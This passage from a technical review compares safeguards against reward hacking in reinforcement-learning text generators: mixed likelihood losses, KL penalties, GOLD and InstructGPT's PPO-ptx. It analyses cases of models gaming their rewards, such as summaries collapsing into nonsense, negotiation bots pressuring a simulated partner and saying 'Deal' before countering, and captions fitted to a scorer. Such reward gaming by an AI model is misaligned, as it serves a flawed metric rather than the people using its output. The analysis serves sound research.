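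Even these shares understate the influence of the likelihood loss, because the reward updates partly cancel out. The same ordinary words appear in samples that score above the greedy output and in samples that score below it, so the reward updates sometimes raise their probability and sometimes lower it. The likelihood updates are smaller but always push towards the reference wording.

An exploit that raises the reward on nearly every article doesn't cancel in this way. By the threshold from the three-way example, a weight this high should allow even exploits with a tiny advantage. The raters' scores suggest that Paulus and colleagues' model did much better than that. Something missing from the example must have helped. Perhaps shared parameters carried fluency from one prefix to another, or training simply ended before the exploits took hold.

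### A question-answering reward

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, kept the mixed loss but changed the reward. They generated questions by blanking out names in the article's sentences, then used a question-answering model to find the missing names in the summary. The reward adds ROUGE-L to two scores, one for how well the model finds the right names and one for its confidence in them.

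They checked this idea against the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. None of the rank correlations with those ratings was strong. ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance, while the question-answering model's confidence reached 0.33 and 0.31. A separate language model's estimate of how predictable the text was reached 0.21 for readability, which gives some support to Paulus and colleagues' idea that such probabilities track readability better than ROUGE does.

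Scialom and colleagues then trained summarisers on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. One version of the new reward weighted the three scores equally, and another took its coefficients from a regression on the old ratings. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles that were not used in the regression.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
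| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question-answering reward, equal coefficients | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Question-answering reward, fitted coefficients | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-L row is the closest thing here to a replication of Paulus and colleagues, but it can't be counted as a success for the mixed loss. Scialom and colleagues write that all their reward-trained models used the mixed loss, yet the one trained on ROUGE-L has a readability of 2.14, and its summaries often began sensibly but soon turned into meaningless text. They give $\gamma$ for the question-answering rewards but not for this run. If it was 0.9984, as in the original paper, the mixed loss failed badly on the same kind of articles. If the run in effect used reward alone, it repeats the original paper's failure with reward alone.

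For the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues tried $\gamma = 0.9984$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and got better results with 0.5. In their formula, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 increases the weight of the likelihood loss relative to the reward loss by a factor of 624. This contradicts their conclusion that, with a better reward, they no longer needed the likelihood loss to keep summaries readable. They showed that a better reward together with much more weight on the likelihood loss gives readable summaries, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

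The choice of reward mattered even with that much imitation. The two question-answering versions used the same $\gamma$ but differed by a full point in readability. ROUGE-L accounts for a third of the coefficients in the less readable version and less than a quarter in the other, which is consistent with ROUGE-L reducing readability. Both versions beat plain likelihood training on relevance, but neither beat it on readability.

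In further runs, half of the training articles had no reference summary, so the likelihood loss and ROUGE-L applied only to the other half. Compared with the fitted version above, readability fell by 0.07 to 0.56 points and relevance rose by 0.05 to 0.59. Less imitation of reference summaries would produce that pattern, but the other changes in those runs might also have produced it. Those runs also altered the reward and added new articles, some of them social media posts.

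### Papers that copied the recipe

Later papers routinely used the mixed loss and cited Paulus and colleagues to justify it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022) added it because training on ROUGE alone "may cause too many repetitions", but they did not test this by training a model on reward alone. Their model was BART, which had been pretrained on a large body of general text. They also copied the weight of 0.9984, and used it for how-to guides from WikiHow and for a reward that combined ROUGE-L with scores for novelty, coverage and length, although a weight chosen for one reward is not a reliable choice for another.

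Fu and colleagues measured whether reward training with the mixed loss keeps summaries faithful to the article, which the original study addressed with only a single example. They used FactCC, an automatic checker that estimates whether the source supports a summary. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score was 82.7 after likelihood training, 75.1 after mixed training with a conventional reward, and 57.2 with their combined reward, whose coefficients they learned from the reference summaries.

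This decline in FactCC scores doesn't establish that the reward-trained models invented more, because human-written references score only 41.4. Fu and colleagues suggest that the checker penalizes paraphrasing. The share of three-word sequences not found in the article was 14% after likelihood training, 26% and 59% in the two reward-trained models, and 76% in the references, so the models copied less as their FactCC scores fell. On WikiHow, the three models' FactCC scores were within two points of one another. Neither set of scores provides evidence that the mixed loss protects factual accuracy, and the false sentence about Button suggests that it doesn't.

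Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, came closer to testing the mixed loss itself. Before their main experiments, they tried five mixing weights on nine datasets with PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser. In their formula, $\gamma$ is the weight on the likelihood loss. The table below converts $\gamma$ and lists validation ROUGE-1 for two of the datasets, news from CNN and the Daily Mail and medical papers from PubMed. The short run used 1,000 training examples and 2,000 updates. The long runs used the full training sets, with 12,000 updates for news and 10,000 for PubMed.

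| Share of the reward loss ($\gamma$) | News, short run | News, long run | PubMed, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.98 | 35.56 | 10.98 |
| 0.3 | 40.44 | 29.17 | 6.34 |
| 0.5 | 39.79 | 24.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 39.47 | 15.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 40.30 | 3.50 | 1.04 |

In the long runs, more imitation gave much better results. The likelihood loss was guarding against a breakdown of training rather than against reward hacking. ROUGE was the reward in these runs, so a model that hacked the reward should have a high ROUGE score. Instead, ROUGE collapsed, which means the models failed to optimise their reward at all.

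After 2,000 updates on news, the weight hardly mattered, but after 12,000 it determined whether the summariser was usable. A short trial can therefore make a harmful weight look harmless, although the long run also used far more data.

These numbers are limited evidence. Each comes from one run with a batch size of one. Parnell and colleagues also describe building their candidate summaries by predicting each word from the true preceding words. If the trial runs did the same, the reward loss never trained the model to continue its own text, which might explain why the model wrote so badly when it had to.

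For their main experiments, Parnell and colleagues replaced the basic policy gradient with two variants. One updates the model only on samples that beat the baseline, and the other compares two or three candidates at once. When they used all the training data, they set $\gamma$ to 0.1 on eight of the nine datasets. The mixtures beat likelihood training on most datasets by small margins, such as 40.88 against 40.58 ROUGE-1 on news. They included no reward-only run and no human ratings, so the results show that a little reward can improve ROUGE without ruining training, but not that readers would prefer the text.

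### Negotiation

All these summarisation rewards include ROUGE, which ties them to the reference outputs even without the likelihood loss. Reward hacking is harder for the mixed loss to limit when the reward doesn't depend on the references. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) studied such a case in *Deal or No Deal?*, using a bargaining game. Two players chat in English about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The reward is the player's own score, so it doesn't measure the quality of the language.

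Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluently but compromised too easily. They then had it practise on simulated conversations and rewarded it for its score. After every four reward updates, they made one update on the human conversations. As with $\gamma$, the ratio of one to four understates the share of imitation, because the imitation step used a learning rate five times as high and covered 16 training examples at once.

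The model's language remained good. Its perplexity on human-written messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity expresses the model's uncertainty about the next word as a number of equally likely choices. Lewis and colleagues point out that even this small change may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. They also found that the overwhelming majority of messages the model had not copied from its training data were fluent.

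It is less clear whether the imitation updates kept the language fluent, because the model also trained against a frozen copy of the imitation model, and no experiment removed only the imitation updates. The partner was frozen because the language diverged from human English when both partners learned.

Neither safeguard prevented a failure in the bargaining experiment. Against the frozen, simulated partner, the average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, it fell from 4.7 to 4.3, counting failed negotiations as zero, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The reward-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to end without a deal.

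This is reward hacking, even though the English is good. The simulated partner was in effect part of the scoring rule, and the policy learned to exploit its tendency to give in to persistent demands. Imitating human messages could do little to prevent this, because the problem was the strategy behind the demands, and a person might well have written any one of them.

Another fault came from the references. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. They attribute this to the human conversations, where such openings usually came near the end and the other player rarely kept negotiating after one. The model had learned from the references that these words make an offer likely to succeed. The likelihood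 loss makes this kind of exploit easier to find because it teaches the pattern the exploit depends on.

### Captions scored by CLIP

Image captioning can also use a reward that needs no reference caption. OpenAI's CLIP model represents images and texts as lists of numbers, so a caption can be scored by its similarity to the image. Captioning models trained by imitation tend to write generic sentences that would fit many photographs, whereas a CLIP reward favours captions that distinguish one image from others. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), captions from models trained with this reward were better than human-written references at retrieving the right image from a collection. One generated caption mentioned a restaurant's blue sign, which none of the references did.

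A score above the human level seems to reflect better captions in some cases and text that merely suits the scorer in others. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that incoherent text can earn a high CLIP reward, and adds a penalty for repetition and a bonus for text to which a language model assigns high probability. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to train on CLIP-style rewards have led to ungrammatical and repetitive captions. It also criticizes CIDEr, an older score based on overlap with reference captions, for pulling captions towards the style of the references and losing detail.

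There is some evidence that further training on reference captions can undo damage from reward training. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines a published captioner whose reward combined CLIP with a score for grammar. Its captions were longer and scored lower on the standard measures than those of a model trained on CIDEr, and they used a smaller vocabulary than those of a likelihood-only model. Further training on reference captions restored the overall quality, which the paper says over-optimisation of CLIP had degraded. However, most standard measures compare captions with references, so training on references would raise the scores in any case. The reference training also came after the reward training, so the result doesn't show that combining the two would have prevented the damage.

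Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, brought the references into reward training itself. They accept that a CLIP-style reward can do without reference captions, and argue that the captions are still useful. One of their uses is a weighted likelihood loss,

$$L = -s(y^*, x) \sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

where $s(y^*, x)$ is the similarity between the reference caption and the image. This is the reward loss without a baseline, applied to a caption that a person wrote instead of one that the policy sampled. It lets reward training reinforce good human captions that the policy might never produce. The weight favours the more distinctive references, so a vague caption pulls less strongly on the policy than it would under the ordinary mixed loss. The documentation of IMATAG and CNRS's *wtf rl*, the code for the paper, makes the same point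 about focusing on the most distinctive human samples.

Chaffin and colleagues also use the reference captions to train a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell human captions from generated ones. Its score discourages the policy from writing captions that look machine-made, and is intended specifically to guard against reward hacking. Unlike the likelihood loss, the discriminator scores complete captions that the policy generates, including the strange ones. However, it adds another learned score that the policy may learn to fool. The third use of the references is to include them in the pool of captions that serves as a baseline for the reward, which sets a high standard for the policy's samples.

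Chaffin and colleagues report highly distinctive, well-written captions on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Their strategy used the human reference captions in three ways, so the result can't be attributed to the weighted likelihood loss alone. It does support keeping human captions in training when the reward doesn't require them.

Some newer captioning work builds the safeguard against reward hacking into the reward itself. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains on a score computed from differences between individual claims, each checked against the image, instead of one overall judgement of the caption. A model can exploit this reward by claiming very little, since a caption with few claims contains few errors. The experiments therefore look at coverage as well as false claims, to see whether the model has learned to leave things out to avoid errors.

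## The objection that staying near the references gives up the gains

One attraction of reinforcement learning is that a model might learn to write better text than its references. The likelihood loss works against this, because raising the probability of the references lowers the probability of everything else. The computer scientist He He (2022), in the lecture slides *Text Generation by Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objects that staying close to the references "defeats the purpose of RL" and says the improvement is marginal in practice. If that is right, the mixed loss keeps text readable mainly by stopping the reward from having much effect.

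### What the likelihood loss can cost

The earlier example with three continuations shows how an improvement can disappear. In that example, $c$ never occurred in the references and the scoring rule overrated it. If the scoring rule were right and $c$ were better than anything in the references, the gradients would be the same. A mixing weight of 2/3 or less would still eliminate $c$, and with a weight of 0.8 the policy would still produce it only half the time. The likelihood loss depends only on what the references contain, so it suppresses continuations missing from them whether they are improvements or exploits.

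It also preserves the references' mistakes. Suppose translators usually get an idiom wrong, so that 80% of the references contain the wrong version and 20% the right one. The reward is reliable and gives 1 to the right version and 0 to the wrong one. If $p$ is the probability of the right version, training settles where the two losses balance:

$$\gamma\, p\,(1 - p) = (1 - \gamma)(p - 0.2)$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ this gives $p \approx 0.45$, so the model still gets the idiom wrong 55% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the error rate is 19%, and training on reward alone would remove the mistake.

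How much of the gain is given up depends heavily on the weight, though. At the weight of 0.9984 used by Paulus and colleagues, the wrong version would survive only about 0.1% of the time. The objection is therefore much stronger against mixtures with a lot of imitation than against the best-known version of the mixed loss.

Pang and He (2020) give the argument in more detail in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. To keep a policy from getting stuck on outputs that get no reward, researchers usually start from a likelihood-trained model, continue to train on likelihood, or do both. Pang and He argue that this biases the policy towards the likelihood solution and so often leads to marginal gains. For the marginal gains, they cite two studies of machine translation, the task where researchers have examined the question most closely.

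### Small gains in translation

Google's translation system is an early, large-scale example. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained it on likelihood until it stopped improving. They then trained it on a sum of the two objectives, with a weight of 1 on the reward and 0.017 on likelihood ($\gamma \approx 0.983$), keeping the likelihood term to stabilise training. The reward was a variant of BLEU for single sentences, defined as the lower of two values: the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output.

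| | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight models combined, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| The same combined models, human rating (0 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

BLEU rose for French and fell slightly for German. Human raters saw no improvement in the French translations, which they still scored below the reference translations' 4.82. Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 test sentences may have been too few, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what raters value. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

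Part of the French gain also overlapped with the gain from a simpler fix to beam search, a decoding rule that keeps several partial translations at once and extends the most promising ones. With basic beam search, reward training raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0, a gain of 1.7 points. After Wu and colleagues adjusted the search to allow for length and to cover the whole source sentence, reward training raised the best score from 31.4 to 32.2, a gain of 0.8 points.

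These results fit the objection, but they don't show that the likelihood loss caused the small gains, because Wu and colleagues report no run on reward alone. The weight they gave the likelihood loss makes it an unlikely cause. At that weight, by the threshold from the three-way example, a rare but better choice should become more common if it scores more than 0.017 above the average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

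*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* made the missing comparison on three tasks, with at least five runs per setting. All models were first trained with maximum likelihood, and the reward was BLEU.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Mixed, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

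The mixture gained more than reward alone on all three tasks, and about twice as much on English–German. It should have gained less if the likelihood loss held the policy back. The experiments covered six weights from $\gamma = 1$ down to 0.1, and increasing imitation by lowering $\gamma$ below 0.7 brought no further benefit.

The gains are still small. On Chinese–English, the same study got a slightly larger improvement without any reward, by having the model translate four million extra Chinese sentences and adding the translations to its likelihood training. That raised BLEU to 25.31. But reward training still helped when the starting model was better. A model trained on extra text in both languages scored 26.13, and mixed training raised its score to 26.73.

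One of the study's findings does support the critics' emphasis on exploration. When the outputs for the reward loss came from beam search, which stays with the policy's most likely translations, BLEU on English–German rose only from 27.02 to 27.04. With random sampling, it rose to 27.23.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, also found that imitation helped. They compared several losses that score whole outputs and concluded that the best results required combining these with a token-by-token likelihood loss. One combination was a weighted sum. Another used the whole-output loss on examples where the model predicted the reference at least as well as a fixed likelihood-trained model did, and the likelihood loss on the rest.

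This conditional rule answers part of the objection, because the likelihood loss has no influence until the policy starts to get worse at predicting the references. With a fixed weight, the loss keeps pushing the policy toward them even when it still predicts them well.

Edunov and colleagues found that using the references more directly, by adding the reference to the candidate outputs in the whole-output loss, could destabilise training. The model learned to give almost all outputs a low probability while keeping the reference slightly more probable than the rest, and this ruined the outputs it generated itself.

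None of these experiments tests the objection's strongest claim, that imitation prevents a policy from surpassing its references. BLEU, like ROUGE-L in the summarisation experiments, rewards closeness to the reference, so imitation conflicts little with the reward and may simply provide a steadier signal. A fair test would need both a reward and human judges that score good outputs highly even when they differ from the reference.

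### Gains without an informative reward

The small gains in translation may have nothing to do with the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English model on likelihood and then with REINFORCE, using an estimate of BLEU as the reward. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

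A constant reward has no effect on average, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. But a model rarely samples from a given prefix often enough for the updates to average out. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the likely word's logit rises by 0.1 each time that word is sampled and falls by 0.9 each time the other is. These changes cancel on average because the likely word is sampled nine times as often. But with only five samples, the model has at least a 59% chance of drawing the likely word every time, which only raises that word's probability.

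In most places, the most likely words become even more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their translation model, average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training with the BLEU reward. They expected a sharper distribution to raise BLEU because earlier work on language models had matched the gains of another training method just by sharpening the model's predictions.

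They also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens to see how well REINFORCE corrects mistakes. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that the model initially ranked highest earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token reached first place only if it had started in second. In the real translation model, when the correct token wasn't already first, it was fourth or lower about half the time. This suggests that reward training can correct the model when the right token is already close to first, but is too slow to fix larger errors.

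Part of the objection holds, because starting from a likelihood-trained model does limit what the policy explores. But Choshen and colleagues describe no likelihood loss after the initial training, so such a loss can't explain why their gain was only 0.42 points. Pang and He's paper and He He's slides cite two studies for marginal gains, this one and the 2018 comparison in which adding the likelihood loss increased the gain. Neither study shows that the added loss kept the gains small.

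The constant-reward test also applies more narrowly than it first seems. With the self-critical loss, a constant reward wouldn't change the model at all. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant baseline stopped their model from learning, which makes their suspicion about that model's gains more convincing. But this doesn't show that the reward is irrelevant elsewhere. Training on reward alone badly damaged the readability of Paulus and colleagues' summaries, a much larger change than one would expect from an uninformative reward.

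In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested Choshen and colleagues' claims in a wider range of settings and found evidence against them. They experimented with adaptation to text from the same domain and from a new one, and stressed the importance of exploration and reward scaling.

A new domain is a good place to look for an effect of the reward because a likelihood-trained model has more left to learn there. Choshen and colleagues ran both training stages on the same collection of translations, so the first stage may already have made the easy improvements.

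The number of samples may matter as much. *ESRL* (2023) proposes a more efficient way to sample during reward training and tests it on IWSLT'14, a German–English translation benchmark. Likelihood training scored 34.57 BLEU. REINFORCE with one sample per input scored 0.16 points higher, at 34.73, while the paper's own method, with BLEU as the reward and twenty samples, scored 1.25 points above likelihood training, at 35.82. The method differs from REINFORCE in more than the number of samples, so sample count may not account for all of the difference. Still, the single-sample result understates what reward training can achieve.

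### GOLD

Pang and He responded to the same difficulties by giving up exploration altogether. They accept that sampling may lead to good outputs that differ from the reference, but argue that no available reward function could reliably identify them. On that view, the benefit of exploring is limited, and the policy may as well learn from the references alone. Their method, called GOLD, is a weighted version of the likelihood loss:

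$$L_{GOLD} = -\sum_t w_t\, Q_t \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

The weight $w_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the reference token, and it is held fixed in each update. $Q_t$ is the reward for that token and the five after it. In the GOLD-s version, $Q_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that a separate likelihood-trained model gives to those six tokens, so ordinary wording earns more than strange wording. If $w_t$ and $Q_t$ were both 1, the objective would be the likelihood loss.

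The weight comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. Here the references replace the policy's own samples, and an example gets more weight if the policy would have been likely to generate it. An exact correction would multiply the probabilities of all the tokens so far. Pang and He use only the current token's probability, because training with the full product was slow and hard to tune.

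The effect is clearest in the earlier reference "police killed the gunman", where the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The table shows how strongly each loss raises the logit of the reference word, leaving out $Q_t$.

| Reference word | Probability | Likelihood loss | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| killed | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
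| gunman | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Likelihood training pushes hardest on "killed", the word the model finds least likely. GOLD pushes harder on "police" and "gunman", which the model half expects already. Likelihood training tries to cover every wording that people use, even if this spreads some probability over bad outputs as well. GOLD gives up on some of those wordings to make the rest more reliable. (In practice, Pang and He set a minimum on the weight, usually 0.1 to 0.2, so that the model doesn't ignore hard words completely.)

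GOLD-s beat likelihood training on every task tested. With the pretrained model BART, BLEU for writing questions about a passage rose from 20.68 to 21.98, and ROUGE-2 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 21.28 to 22.09. On IWSLT'14, with a smaller model, BLEU rose from 34.64 to 35.45, a smaller gain than *ESRL* reports with twenty samples.

People also compared outputs from GOLD and likelihood training on 200 examples per task:

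| Task | Preferred GOLD | Preferred likelihood | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writing | 38.0% | 28.5% | 33.5% |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 37.5% | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| BBC summaries | 35.0% | 21.5% | 43.5% |

With ties excluded, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for questions roughly one time in ten. The gaps for summaries are harder to explain by chance. But the raters saw the reference summary instead of the article and chose the output closer to it in meaning, so they couldn't have rewarded a summary for being better than the reference.

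GOLD makes the distribution sharper, so the question Choshen and colleagues asked about REINFORCE also applies to it. Much of GOLD's advantage under random sampling probably comes from sharpening. When older question-writing models sampled from their 20 most likely words at each step, BLEU was 10.08 after likelihood training and 15.38 after GOLD. With greedy decoding the gap was smaller, 14.13 against 16.06. Scaling up the model's confidence wouldn't change which word ranks first, so GOLD must also have improved some rankings.

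GOLD also seems to reduce the damage from exposure bias. In human ratings of 736 generated questions, quality fell after about 14 words for the likelihood-trained model but stayed fairly steady for GOLD. Pang and He attribute this to training on prefixes like those the model generates. That explanation fits poorly with their approximation, which still trains on reference prefixes and adjusts only for the current token. A simpler explanation is that a sharper model makes fewer unlikely choices and so produces unfamiliar text less often.

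Pang and He also tested the mixed approach that He He's slides criticise, training the older models with equal numbers of likelihood and policy-gradient updates and using BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward. The question-writing score rose only from 14.23 to 14.55, against 16.10 for GOLD. They kept the likelihood updates because training became very unstable without them. They don't report results for smaller shares of likelihood updates, so the comparison can't show that those updates caused the small gain. Policy-gradient training added just as little when it started from GOLD, taking the score from 16.10 to 16.38.

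GOLD's main drawback is that it reduces variety. On reference questions, the older model's perplexity rose from 29 to 158, meaning it gave some human wordings very low probabilities. Pang and He found about as many distinct words and phrases across GOLD's BBC summaries as across those produced after likelihood training, so GOLD mainly narrows the range of answers to any one input. They consider one good answer enough for translation or summarisation, but not for creative writing, and warn that a chatbot trained this way might settle on one common reply. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that GOLD had the most repetition and the least diversity in one of its comparisons.

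GOLD is an odd answer to the complaint that references hold a policy back, because it trains only on references and so can't discover and reinforce a better output. It improves the choice among things people already write. The slides acknowledge this limit and name robust reward functions as the key challenge in going further. The argument for dropping the likelihood loss therefore depends on the quality of the reward that would replace it.

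### A policy that hardly moves hardly hacks

The translation experiments mostly measure the size of the gain, which is a separate question from how much reward hacking occurred. Their main metric is BLEU, which is usually the reward or closely related to it, so a policy that exploited the reward would still look successful. The exception is Google's human ratings, which stayed flat while BLEU rose by 0.81 points. If 500 sentences are enough to trust the ratings, this counts as a mild case of reward hacking under the usual definition, though the translations did not become gibberish.

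We can't credit the likelihood loss for that, because the BLEU score of Choshen and colleagues' model also changed very little, and they describe no likelihood loss during its reward training. A policy has little opportunity to learn an exploit if training barely changes what it writes, and a low learning rate, few samples or an early stop could also keep that change small.

GOLD's protection against exploits is similarly limited. Because the policy never samples during training, it can't find and reinforce a bad output that scores highly, but it also can't explore. The GOLD slides describe a failed attempt to use a less restrictive reward, learned from human-annotated translations, which helped only with small amounts of data. They warn that models can exploit shortcuts like length or particular phrases in such rewards.

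Testing whether the likelihood loss does more than slow the policy down requires comparing models that have gained the same amount of reward. Paulus and colleagues' mixed-loss summaries were far more readable than the reward-only ones, but they had also gained less ROUGE-L. Researchers would need to stop a reward-only model at the mixture's ROUGE-L score and compare the two. If raters found its summaries just as readable, early stopping would have preserved readability without the likelihood loss. If they found them less readable, training on the references must have steered the policy towards better ways of earning the same reward.

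## The view that a drift penalty or a better reward protects more

If the mixed loss protects text mainly by keeping the policy from changing much, developers could limit the change directly and do without reference outputs. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for outputs that have become more likely than they were under the starting model. Neither safeguard removes the errors in the reward, so some researchers would rather work on correcting those.

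### The KL penalty and its optimum

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. During reward training, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually one that has finished likelihood training. Each output $y$ that the policy samples then earns an adjusted reward:

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

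Here $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability for the output, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, while one that has become less likely gains a bonus. The average log ratio over the policy's own outputs is its KL divergence from the starting model, so the policy maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times that divergence.

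To find the best policy, suppose two outputs had different adjusted rewards. Moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would improve the objective, so at the optimum all outputs must have the same adjusted reward. Setting the expression above equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all outputs.

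In the earlier choice among $a$, $b$ and $c$, the bad continuation $c$ has a reward of 1 and the others 0.5. The formula therefore multiplies the odds of $c$ by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$. If the starting model gives $c$ a probability of 0.01, that probability rises to about 0.03 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.60 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Under a KL penalty, the exploit's final probability depends on its starting probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the starting probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the final probability from about 0.60 to about 0.015. Under the mixed loss, a lower starting probability only made the exploit take longer to spread. The idea that implausible outputs stay rare therefore fits the KL penalty better than the mixed loss, which it was meant to justify.

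A drift penalty protects much more strongly against long exploits than short ones. If an exploit requires ten choices in a row, each with probability 0.01, the starting model produces it with probability 10⁻²⁰. With the same advantage of 0.5, its probability reaches one half only if $\beta$ falls to about 0.011. An exploit that requires one such choice reaches one half when $\beta$ falls to about 0.11. A penalty that easily prevents a paragraph of gibberish could therefore still allow the model to write only "Here." in place of a recipe.

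The best value of $\beta$ depends on the task, so developers have to search for it. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, trained models to explain an answer as a list of linked concepts. They tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and got the best results at 0.3. At 0.1 the model padded its explanations, for instance by stating that cosmetic surgery is a synonym of plastic surgery and then the reverse. Near 1.0 it performed almost the same as the starting model. *ODIN* (2024), a study of chatbots that learn to write overlong answers, found the same trade-off. A larger $\beta$ kept answers from growing, but they did worse in comparisons with the starting model's answers.

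### What the two safeguards penalise

The likelihood loss keeps the policy near the reference outputs, while the KL penalty keeps it near its starting model, so they respond to different changes. We can see the difference by comparing two ways the policy could move away from its starting model in the earlier example, where the reference outputs contain $a$ 80% of the time and $b$ 20%.

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Rise in likelihood loss | KL divergence |
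|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost never writes $b$ | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Writes $c$ half the time | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.68 | 1.61 |

The likelihood loss averages over the references, so it rises most when the policy stops covering something people write. The KL divergence averages over the policy's own outputs, so it rises most when the policy often writes something the starting model would not. If $c$ had started at 0.0001, the divergence in the last row would be 3.9, while the likelihood loss would still rise by about 0.7.

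The mixed loss with a weight of 0.8 also settles at that last row. The KL penalty looks better suited to preventing exploits, but it does little to preserve variety, because dropping $b$ adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The KL penalty also applies after prefixes that no reference output contains, such as "the council closed the flood", because the starting model assigns a probability to every next word. Those probabilities may be unreliable on such strange text. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, point out that likelihood-trained models often give high probability to repetitive text and to translations that are far too short. If the policy starts producing either, the penalty may be small.

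With a KL penalty, an exploit with above-average reward always becomes more common than it was in the starting model. Mixing in the likelihood loss can make the exploit rarer than it was in the starting model, or eliminate it, which is an advantage if that model has bad habits that don't appear in the references.

### InstructGPT

Developers can also use both safeguards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models made from GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. *ODIN* cites this work for using a KL penalty against reward hacking.

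Reward training made the models worse than GPT-3 at some things, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed the PPO updates with updates that raised the likelihood of text from GPT-3's original training data, a variant they named PPO-ptx. (*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* writes the weight of this likelihood term as $\gamma$, so there $\gamma = 0$ means no imitation at all.)

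The added likelihood term greatly reduced the drops in public test scores without lowering the contractors' preference for the outputs. Neither result measures reward hacking. The public tests cover skills that the reward may have ignored, and a model can lose those without exploiting anything. The preference scores are more relevant, since the contractors should have given lower ratings to answers that obviously exploited the reward. But Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the term did not lower these scores. The KL penalty may already have removed most of the obvious hacking, or the likelihood term may do little to prevent it.

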